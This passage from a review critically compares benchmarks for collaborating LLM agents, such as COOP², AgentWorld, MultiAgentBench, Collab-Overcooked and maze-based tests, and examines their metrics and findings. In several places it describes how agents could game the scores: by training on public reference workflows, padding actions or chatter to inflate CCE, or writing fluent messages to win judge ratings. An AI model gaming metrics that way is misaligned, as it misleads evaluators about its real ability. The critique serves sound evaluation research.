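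The program also scores only the part of a request written in the game's command format. A model that asks clearly in English but makes a mistake in the command gets no credit, so IC partly measures how well a model follows the format.

It would also be fairly easy to train a model to score well. The references are public and each level has only one workflow, so a model could learn six sequences and substitute the ingredients. Sun and colleagues suggest using IC and RC to find and correct weaknesses in models, but after such training, a high score on the same 30 dishes would be weak evidence that a model could collaborate on a new task.

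### Comparing actions with the rules of the world

A benchmark doesn't need a list of solutions if its rules state what each joint action requires. Yang and colleagues published a framework based on this idea in 2026 as *EmCoop*, and later revised it and renamed it COOP². One of its two environments, CUBE, is a grid on which agents push blocks into a goal area, and a block of weight three needs three agents on the same side. The other, MA-Crafter, is a two-dimensional survival game in which agents gather materials and make tools:

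| Resource | Agents needed | Tool each agent needs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 1 | None | 1 |
| Stone | 1 | Wooden pickaxe | 10 |
| Coal | 2 | Wooden pickaxe | 25 |
| Iron | 3 | Stone pickaxe | 25 |
| Diamond | 3 | Iron pickaxe | 80 |

The agents must also stand within one step of the resource and collect it at the same time. Whenever agents try to collect something, a program checks whether enough of them were close enough (the spatial condition), acted together (temporal) and had the right tool (dependency). It records a deficit for each condition, from 0 if fully met to 1 if not met at all. If three agents try to mine iron and one has no stone pickaxe, the dependency deficit should be about a third. The final figures are averages over all attempts in a run.

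The method doesn't need a reference sequence or a language model as judge. Unlike IC and RC, which begin with a request, it also covers teamwork without communication. For example, three agents that arrive at the same iron deposit and mine it together meet its conditions even if they exchange no messages.

The program checks only what the agents attempt, which is a weakness. The table shows results for teams of six GPT-5.4 agents, averaged over five runs. In the middle row, one agent leads the others. In the last row, the agents speak in turn before they act.

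| Communication | Points | Spatial deficit | Temporal deficit | Dependency deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 691 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Through a leader | 230 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| In turn | 35 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The team with the smallest deficits earned by far the fewest points. Runs end after a fixed amount of real time, and the agents that spoke in turn completed only 21 steps on average, against 68 for those that didn't talk. Yang and colleagues also observe that agents speaking in turn tend to follow the earlier speakers and are less likely to move on to more valuable resources. A team could keep its deficits near zero by gathering only wood, which requires no tool or partner. Low deficits therefore mean little unless the team also earned a good number of points.

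The deficits do help to explain failures when they are read together with the points. Dependency deficits were generally smaller for GPT-5.4 than for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, whereas spatial deficits stayed high even for the stronger model. The size of one effect is uncertain, because the paper's text gives dependency failures of up to 93% for teams of three GPT-5.4-mini agents with a leader, but its results table gives a deficit of 0.57 for the same teams.

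Yang and colleagues also use the conditions during a run. Before the agents act, a program predicts from their plans whether a group will meet the conditions for its target. If not, it starts a conversation between those agents and shows them which condition they are likely to miss. In one run, three agents had enough material for better tools but kept collecting wood. After the first conversation, they started making tools and later collected stone and coal. A final success rate could not have helped them correct their plans, because it is only available after the run.

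### Tracing a success backward

In COOP², an agent that cuts wood for someone else's pickaxe gets no special credit for helping. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to credit such contributions by starting from the result. It adapts an online role-playing game so that agents take turns. In each round, every agent receives a description of its surroundings and uses one of 13 tools, for example to harvest, craft, fight, hand over an item or chat. One command covers a whole fight, including the walk to the enemy, to make the scores depend less on how well an agent controls its character.

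The benchmark has 100 tasks written by people and 100 variants written by a language model. Each task has 3 to 20 agents with different skills, items and starting places, and a limit of 25 to 55 rounds. The agents can learn about each other's plans only through chat messages. A script written for each task checks whether the team succeeded.

Communication made a large difference to task completion. Teams running on Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0% of the human-written tasks and 54.3% of a subset of 35. The same teams completed only 22.9% when they couldn't send messages, and a single agent with every role and item completed 28.6%, both apparently on that subset.

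To score the process, Shu and colleagues calculate Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), the share of all the agents' actions that contributed to a success. A language model, GPT-4.1, traces the contributions:

1. It reads the record of the run and identifies the final action or actions that achieved the goal.
2. It goes back one round at a time and marks every action that helped to make an already marked action possible.
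3. After the first round, a program divides the number of marked actions by the number of all actions, including chat messages.

In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. The staff requires five sticks and a bead, which the wizard already has. One log yields four sticks. Tracing backward from the final action, crafting the staff, leads to making the sticks, handing over the logs and cutting the wood. In the run that Shu and colleagues show, 12 of 27 actions contributed, so the CCE is 44.4%.

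This method gives credit to an agent that never touches the final product, and it requires no list of solutions. But the judge only reads the record. Nobody reruns the task with an action removed to see whether the team would still succeed, so "causal" here means that a language model considers the action helpful.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average CCE, 0.320, and Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of agents' actions contributed to success. This is misleading because they score every failed task as zero. In the tasks that Gemini's teams completed, the share was 0.609. The average therefore reflects both how often the teams failed and how much effort they wasted when they succeeded. Scoring every failure as zero also hides any differences between failed runs, where a process score would be most useful.

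Shu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1, against a person who independently labeled 84 actions, and the two agreed on 69 of them (82%). Two judging models agreed on 84% of 7,298 actions. The four main models ranked in the same order under three judges, which Shu and colleagues take as evidence that the score is robust.

But the judge has no influence on the success rate, which differs widely between these models and accounts for much of the order. Dividing each model's CCE by its success rate gives the approximate share of useful actions in successful runs, which is the part that depends on the judge:

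| Agents' model | Success rate | Judge: GPT-4.1 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge: Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Here the order of the models changes with every judge. Claude Haiku comes first under GPT-4.1, Gemini under Claude Sonnet 4, and DeepSeek under Llama-4 Maverick. DeepSeek comes last under Claude Sonnet 4, though its figures are based on only 20 successful runs. The models also succeeded at different tasks, so these shares wouldn't rank them fairly even with a perfect judge. The stable order of the CCE scores mostly reflects which models completed more tasks.

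Agents could also raise their CCE without working better together. The judge is told to count any action that is even somewhat helpful, such as moving to a useful place or sending information that helps the team coordinate. An agent could split one walk into several short moves, each of which would count. The score could also encourage agents to chat while they wait. When the wizard has to wait for sticks, waiting counts as an action that contributes nothing, but a message announcing that the wizard is ready might count as a contribution.

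Shu and colleagues also define a contribution score for each agent, the share of its actions that contributed, to show whether a few agents did most of the useful work. They assessed the quality of messages separately. Among 61 faulty messages from Gemini's teams, 23 were out of date or repetitive, as when an agent asked about sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. Another ten mixed up the agents' roles, such as by asking the wrong teammate for coal. These details are more useful for improving a team than the overall share of useful actions.

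### Milestones and marks out of five

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives language models even more discretion. It has six scenarios: writing a research proposal, building in Minecraft, diagnosing database faults, writing software, bargaining, and playing Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. Each task has a set of milestones. In the research scenario, one milestone might be answering the five standard questions about a proposal, such as what the problem is and why it is hard. During the run, a language model decides when the team has reached a milestone and which agents contributed.

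An agent's key performance indicator (KPI) is the number of milestones it contributed to, divided by the total number of milestones. The team's KPI is the average over its agents:

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) ÷ (N × M)

Here N is the number of agents, M is the number of milestones, and n₁ to n_N are the numbers of milestones that the individual agents contributed to.

Suppose three agents reach all four milestones of a task, with one agent responsible for two of them and the others for one each. The team's KPI is 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. An agent working alone that reached all four would have a KPI of 1. A team gets the full score only if every agent contributes to every milestone, so the KPI penalizes a clean division of labor. Agents could raise it by making small contributions to each other's work, if the judge counted them.

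This affects one of the main findings about team size. Zhu and colleagues tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents in the research scenario and found that the KPI fell as teams grew, which they attribute to the greater complexity of collaborating in a larger team. But the formula could produce the same decline if every team reached all the milestones and the larger teams divided the work among more agents. The task score, which measures the quality of the proposal, rose gradually over the same range.

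A language model also rates each team's communication and planning on a five-point scale. Zhu and colleagues average the two ratings and multiply by 20 to get a coordination score out of 100. The model bases the communication rating on the task description, the agents' profiles and their messages, so agents might earn a good rating by writing clear, polite and well-organized messages, regardless of what they do afterwards.

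The two kinds of score diverged widely in Minecraft. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75.0, and the lowest task score, 0.21 out of 100. GPT-4o mini had the highest task score, 33.6, with a coordination score of 61.5. Zhu and colleagues plausibly infer that good coordination can't compensate for poor skills, but the judge may also have mistaken fluent messages for good coordination. We can't tell from the scores alone.

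Zhu and colleagues compared the judge's marks with people's in one scenario, Werewolf. Six people with experience in language research rated 60 games, with two raters for each game. The researchers report that the average communication marks from people and from the judge differed by at most 0.38 points, but in their own table the gap for GPT-4o mini is 0.61. People gave that model 3.61 for communication and Llama 3.1 8B 2.62, while the judge gave both 3.00.

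## Does a low score show poor collaboration or a weak player?

Process scores can show which step a team got wrong, but often not why. If Bob never asks Alice for sliced pumpkin, he may not have realized that he needs her, or he may have lost his place in the recipe, which could also happen if he were cooking alone. Two tanks may score nothing because they ignore each other, because they drive the wrong way, or because the game cannot parse the model's replies. In VillagerBench, a single builder completed only 35% of the complex building, so poor teamwork can't be the only reason larger teams left it unfinished.

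To tell whether a low score comes from poor collaboration or weak individual play, researchers need a test that changes only the need to collaborate and keeps the agents' skill the same. They have tried this in virtual environments with tanks, kitchens and mazes.

### Tanks with and without messages

The first level of BattleAgentBench tests how well a single agent drives a tank. Wang and colleagues report the distance the agent covers, the share of its replies that follow the required format, and the share of those correctly formatted replies that move the tank in the right direction. They then ran the three largest stages once with messages between agents and once without, keeping the teams and goals the same.

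| Model | Progress toward the base, driving alone | Right direction, stage 2 | Average score in stages 5–7 with messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.8 | 90% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.5 | 86% | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.2 | 65% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 5.7 | 63% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 4.7 | 68% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.6 | 65% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
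| GLM-4 9B | 4.0 | 63% | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.9 | 56% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 1.9 | 55% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.8 | 55% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | −1.3 | 45% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Random moves | 1.2 | 52% | 0.4 | Not tested |

The driving results explain some of the low battle scores. Llama 3 8B finished farther from the base than it started, on average, and chose the right direction less often than random moves did. A poor battle score for such a model is weak evidence about its teamwork. Mistral 7B drove better than most of the small models but scored only 0.1 in the large battles, where about half of its replies had the wrong format. In stage 4, only 10% of Gemma 2's replies had the right format, and it scored zero.

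Driving is only one of the skills a battle requires, though. Yi-1.5 9B made much less progress than GPT-3.5 Turbo when driving alone (1.9 against 8.2), yet it scored slightly higher in the large battles.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the runs without messages that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini cooperated effectively, and that cooperation between the other models was useless or harmful. They write that every other model improved without messages, but Llama 3 8B's score fell by 0.3, the same amount as GPT-4o mini's.

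Each stage had only three runs for models accessed through a paid service and five for open ones. GPT-4o mini's averages work out to 37 points over nine games with messages and 34 over nine without, a difference smaller than the five points for a single hit on a base. In stage 7, it scored higher without messages (4.0 against 2.0). The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is stronger, because without messages its total fell from 65 points to 44 and its score dropped in all three stages.

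The weaker models' gains have other possible explanations too. Without messages, a model has less to write, and Qwen2 7B's share of correctly formatted replies in stage 6 rose from 63% to 85%. Its messages may have hurt it by complicating the format, regardless of their content. Removing the channel also stopped the opposing tanks from communicating, so the model under test faced different opponents.

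### Cooks and longer recipes

Sun and colleagues tested ten models in Collab-Overcooked, with the same model playing both cooks. Each pair attempted each dish ten times, or 50 attempts per level. The table shows success rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 68% | 34% | 2% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 76% | 56% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
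| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 64% | 14% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 42% | 22% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 70% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Larger models did much better on easy dishes, but none did well on the hardest. The differences on levels 5 and 6 are tiny, since 2% is one dish out of 50. Sun and colleagues say that o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, collaborates better than GPT-3.5 on simpler tasks. That holds on level 1, but on level 2 o1-mini completed one dish and GPT-3.5 completed four.

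Some decline is inevitable, because a longer recipe gives the cooks more chances to make a mistake. A pair that gets each of Alice's actions right 97% of the time would complete 94% of the level 1 dishes, which need two such actions. It would complete 86% on level 2, which matches GPT-4o's result, but 76% on level 4 and 60% on level 6, where GPT-4o completed 34% and 4%. This calculation leaves out Bob's actions and the chance to correct mistakes, but it suggests that the agents became less reliable on each action as the recipes grew longer.

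Ten human volunteers, playing in five pairs, performed almost perfectly on all six levels. Each pair cooked two randomly chosen dishes per level, with the same information as the agents in a more readable layout. The tasks and time limits are therefore reasonable. But people may have done better than the agents because they collaborate well or because they can follow a recipe without losing their place, and the comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

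Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding to requests than at making them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' training in following instructions and call initiating collaboration the main bottleneck. But making a request takes planning as well as social skill. Bob has to read the recipe, work out which steps are finished and break the next one down into actions, while Alice can often just carry out the list he sends her.

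Sun and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why performance declines. They used level 3 dishes and looked at the five actions Alice takes to prepare the ingredient and pass it to Bob.

The test of the original recipe used situations from recorded games, five for each of the five actions that could be due next. Four models each responded to every situation 20 times. All of them did well on the first action and worse on the later ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B increasingly asked for actions that were not yet due or that Alice had already done, and the smaller Llama model did so more often.

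In the original recipe, "cut a pumpkin into slices" covers all five actions, so the model has to work them out. When the researchers wrote each action as a separate step, accuracy improved but still fell from the first action to the last.

They then rearranged the recipe so that the action due next was always step 1. When the second action was due, the recipe began with putting a bell pepper on the chopping board and told the cook to pick one up only in step 5. The decline largely disappeared.

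Sun and colleagues blame a limited ability to track long chains of actions and a bias, acquired in training, toward the beginning of a sequence. These are problems of memory and planning more than of collaboration. A cook working alone who couldn't tell which steps were finished would also repeat some and skip others. Collaboration may make the problem worse, because Bob has to keep track of Alice's work, but the experiments don't test this.

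The rearranged recipe is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that always asked for step 1, whatever the state of the kitchen, would be right every time in that experiment. With the normal recipe, the same model would be right only about the first action. The improvement therefore shows that the models favor the top of the list, but not that they understood where they were in the task.

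There is no comparison with a single agent cooking the same dishes in a kitchen where it can reach everything. If GPT-4o also failed on level 6 there, collaboration would not be the main obstacle, but if it succeeded, the main obstacle would be the divided kitchen.

### The same maze, alone and in pairs

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, made this comparison with mazes. They chose mazes because one agent can solve them alone, there are many equally good ways to describe them, and a program can check a route. Their main tests used six-by-six grids with walls in 30% of the cells and a shortest route of seven to nine steps on average.

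They tested 32 models in three conditions, 100 times each:

- One agent receives the complete map.
- One agent receives two copies of the map, each with about half the cells hidden. Together, the copies show the whole maze.
- Two copies of the same model receive one incomplete map each and have to talk.

The second condition separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. In the third, the two agents make one move at a time and must agree on each. They have at most 50 messages and no prescribed format, so another model, GPT-4.1, extracts the route from their conversation. A program then tests the route under many possible coordinate systems and uses the most favorable reading.

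The main score gives partial credit:

score = (a − b) ÷ a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the remaining distance to the goal from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps from the goal in an eight-step maze scores 0.75. The score can be negative if the agents end up farther from the goal than they started.

About half the models solved nearly every maze alone with the complete map, and roughly a third did significantly worse with two incomplete maps. Almost all of them did worse in pairs. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39 and reached the goal in only 1% of runs, although the model can solve such mazes alone. Small models trained to imitate larger ones declined the most. Pairs of GPT-5 averaged 0.99, while pairs of its smallest version, GPT-5 nano, averaged 0.38.

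In one failed conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent wrote the row before the column, and the second assumed the opposite. Neither noticed the problem, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in both systems. When they disagreed about whether (1,2) was a wall, the first agent gave in and apologized. This is clearly a failure of collaboration, because a lone agent can't misunderstand its own coordinates in this way.

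Part of the gap may still come from weak play. The lone agent writes out a whole route and has one chance to revise it, while the pair typically exchanges 20 to 40 messages and has to remember its position throughout. Davidson and colleagues argue that the length of the conversation probably isn't the cause, because the messages are short and failed runs rarely reach the 50-message limit. But an agent can lose track of its position even in a short conversation. A lone agent that had to move one step at a time would be a closer comparison.

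Grading errors also affected some results. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes split up to explore the maze, which the grading program could not interpret. GPT-5's few recorded failures on these mazes were also grading errors.

### Which partners helped

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models, with at least 50 runs for each pairing. The order mattered, as the table shows.

| Model A | Model B | Two copies of A | Two copies of B | A speaks first | B speaks first |
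|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok 3 mini | GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

A strong partner usually helped a weak one, especially when the strong model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 began by writing out its whole map, defining its coordinates and asking about particular hidden cells. GPT-4.1 mini began with a vague suggestion to share what was around the starting position. When the weaker model opened, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a step or two ahead. Grok 3 mini was a good partner because it challenged wrong claims. In one exchange, it persuaded Gemini 2.5 Flash to reread its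 map and correct a mistake.

Mixing models did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. When Gemini 2.5 Flash spoke first, its pairing with Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than two copies of either model, but the grading problem means that Claude's score with itself understates how well it did.

The order effect suggested a cheaper way to use a strong model. In "relay inference", o3 takes part in only the first few messages, and then a second copy of the weaker model replaces it. A single opening message from o3 greatly improved pairs of GPT-4.1 mini and of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That message could not have given away the answer, because o3 had seen only half the map. When o3 instead joined two weak models partway through, it helped less the longer they had already talked. This is good evidence that the weak pairs had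 unused skill, since the same models did much better once o3 had settled how to describe the maze.

Davidson and colleagues then had language models label 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, while the rest averaged 0.47. Planning ahead helped only if the agents had first shared and combined their maps. Stronger models did both more often, so the difference reflects general ability as well as conversational habits. The analysis tried to adjust for model strength.

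### More puzzles and better instructions

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Collab-Overcooked) applies the same design to a wider range of tasks than mazes, testing 11 models on 32 puzzles. The puzzles involve finding a path, answering questions about relationships or satisfying a set of constraints. One agent with all the information can solve each puzzle, but neither half of the information is enough on its own. The "tax" is the lone agent's score minus the pair's score, so a model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 in a pair has a tax of 0.3.

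Every model lost most on the spatial puzzles and least on the constraint puzzles. The loss also shrank steadily as models became more capable, and the weakest models lost about half their solo score. So even a measure designed to remove the effect of problem-solving skill tracks general ability. This could mean better models are also better collaborators, or that the paired version still demands skills that the solo version doesn't.

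The researchers found four common faults in the conversations. Agents stated things that neither had been told, didn't ask their partner for missing facts, didn't combine the two halves before deciding, and accepted an answer without checking it. Adding an instruction against each fault to the prompt recovered about 38% of the loss (margin of error: 14 percentage points).

Leaving out the instruction to check answers reduced the recovery to about 10%, the largest drop for any of the four. Checking also helps a lone problem-solver, so this result doesn't fit neatly with the paper's conclusion that the cause is conversational and not a reasoning deficit. But the lone agent could already revise its answer in these tests, and the pairs improved without any change to the model.

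The drawbacks of collaboration are easiest to see on tasks that one agent can do well. *TeamBench* (2026) uses computer permissions to divide reading the specification, editing the work and approving the result among different agents. Teams helped most on tasks where a lone agent scored lowest, and did worse than a lone agent on easier tasks. A benchmark could therefore miss the drawbacks if it had only hard tasks, or the benefits if it had only easy ones.

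### Models of 2026

The Collab-Overcooked and BattleAgentBench scores above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and the maze scores from models released in 2025 or earlier, so none of them is a guide to current models. GPT-5 had already almost closed the gap on small mazes. Two newer tests based on Overcooked used models from 2026.

*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) had one model control both cooks through separate requests, using pictures of the kitchen from above. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 35% of orders over 20 kitchens, while a script that knew the true position of every station completed 21%. A low score can come from misreading the picture or scheduling the work badly, but not from two different models misunderstanding each other, since the same model plays both cooks. Jiao and colleagues ran each model only once per kitchen in each condition, at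 low reasoning effort, so 35% is not an upper limit.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) separates skill from coordination in another way. The researchers asked models to write programs that play Overcooked V2, a later version of the research game. Each model wrote its programs in six independent runs and could test them only with partners from the same run. The researchers then paired programs from different runs. A program's score with a partner from its own run shows how well it plays, and the drop in score with a partner from another run shows how much it relied on habits shared only within its run.

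| Who made the players | Demo Cook Wide kitchen: familiar partner | Unfamiliar partner | Test-time Wide kitchen: familiar partner | Unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training with copies of itself | 195 | 40 | 194 | −30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 202 | 193 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 213 | 211 | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 212 | 203 | 231 | 218 |

The conventionally trained players were nearly as skilled as the others but could not work with unfamiliar partners, a weakness Carroll and colleagues also found in 2019. The programs written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost little of their score with unfamiliar partners in the first kitchen. In the second kitchen, where partners must develop a shared convention during the game, Claude Opus 5's programs lost over 40% of their score with unfamiliar partners, although they played well with familiar ones.

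Unlike the agents in the other benchmarks, these players are programs that an LLM writes beforehand, and the LLM makes no decisions during the game. The programs also can't talk to each other in words. Chirra and colleagues credit the results to more capable models, since an earlier study found that programs written by models such as GPT-5.2 coordinated badly even in simple tasks. But the earlier models wrote each program in one attempt, while the newer ones could test and revise their work, so better models may not account for the whole improvement.
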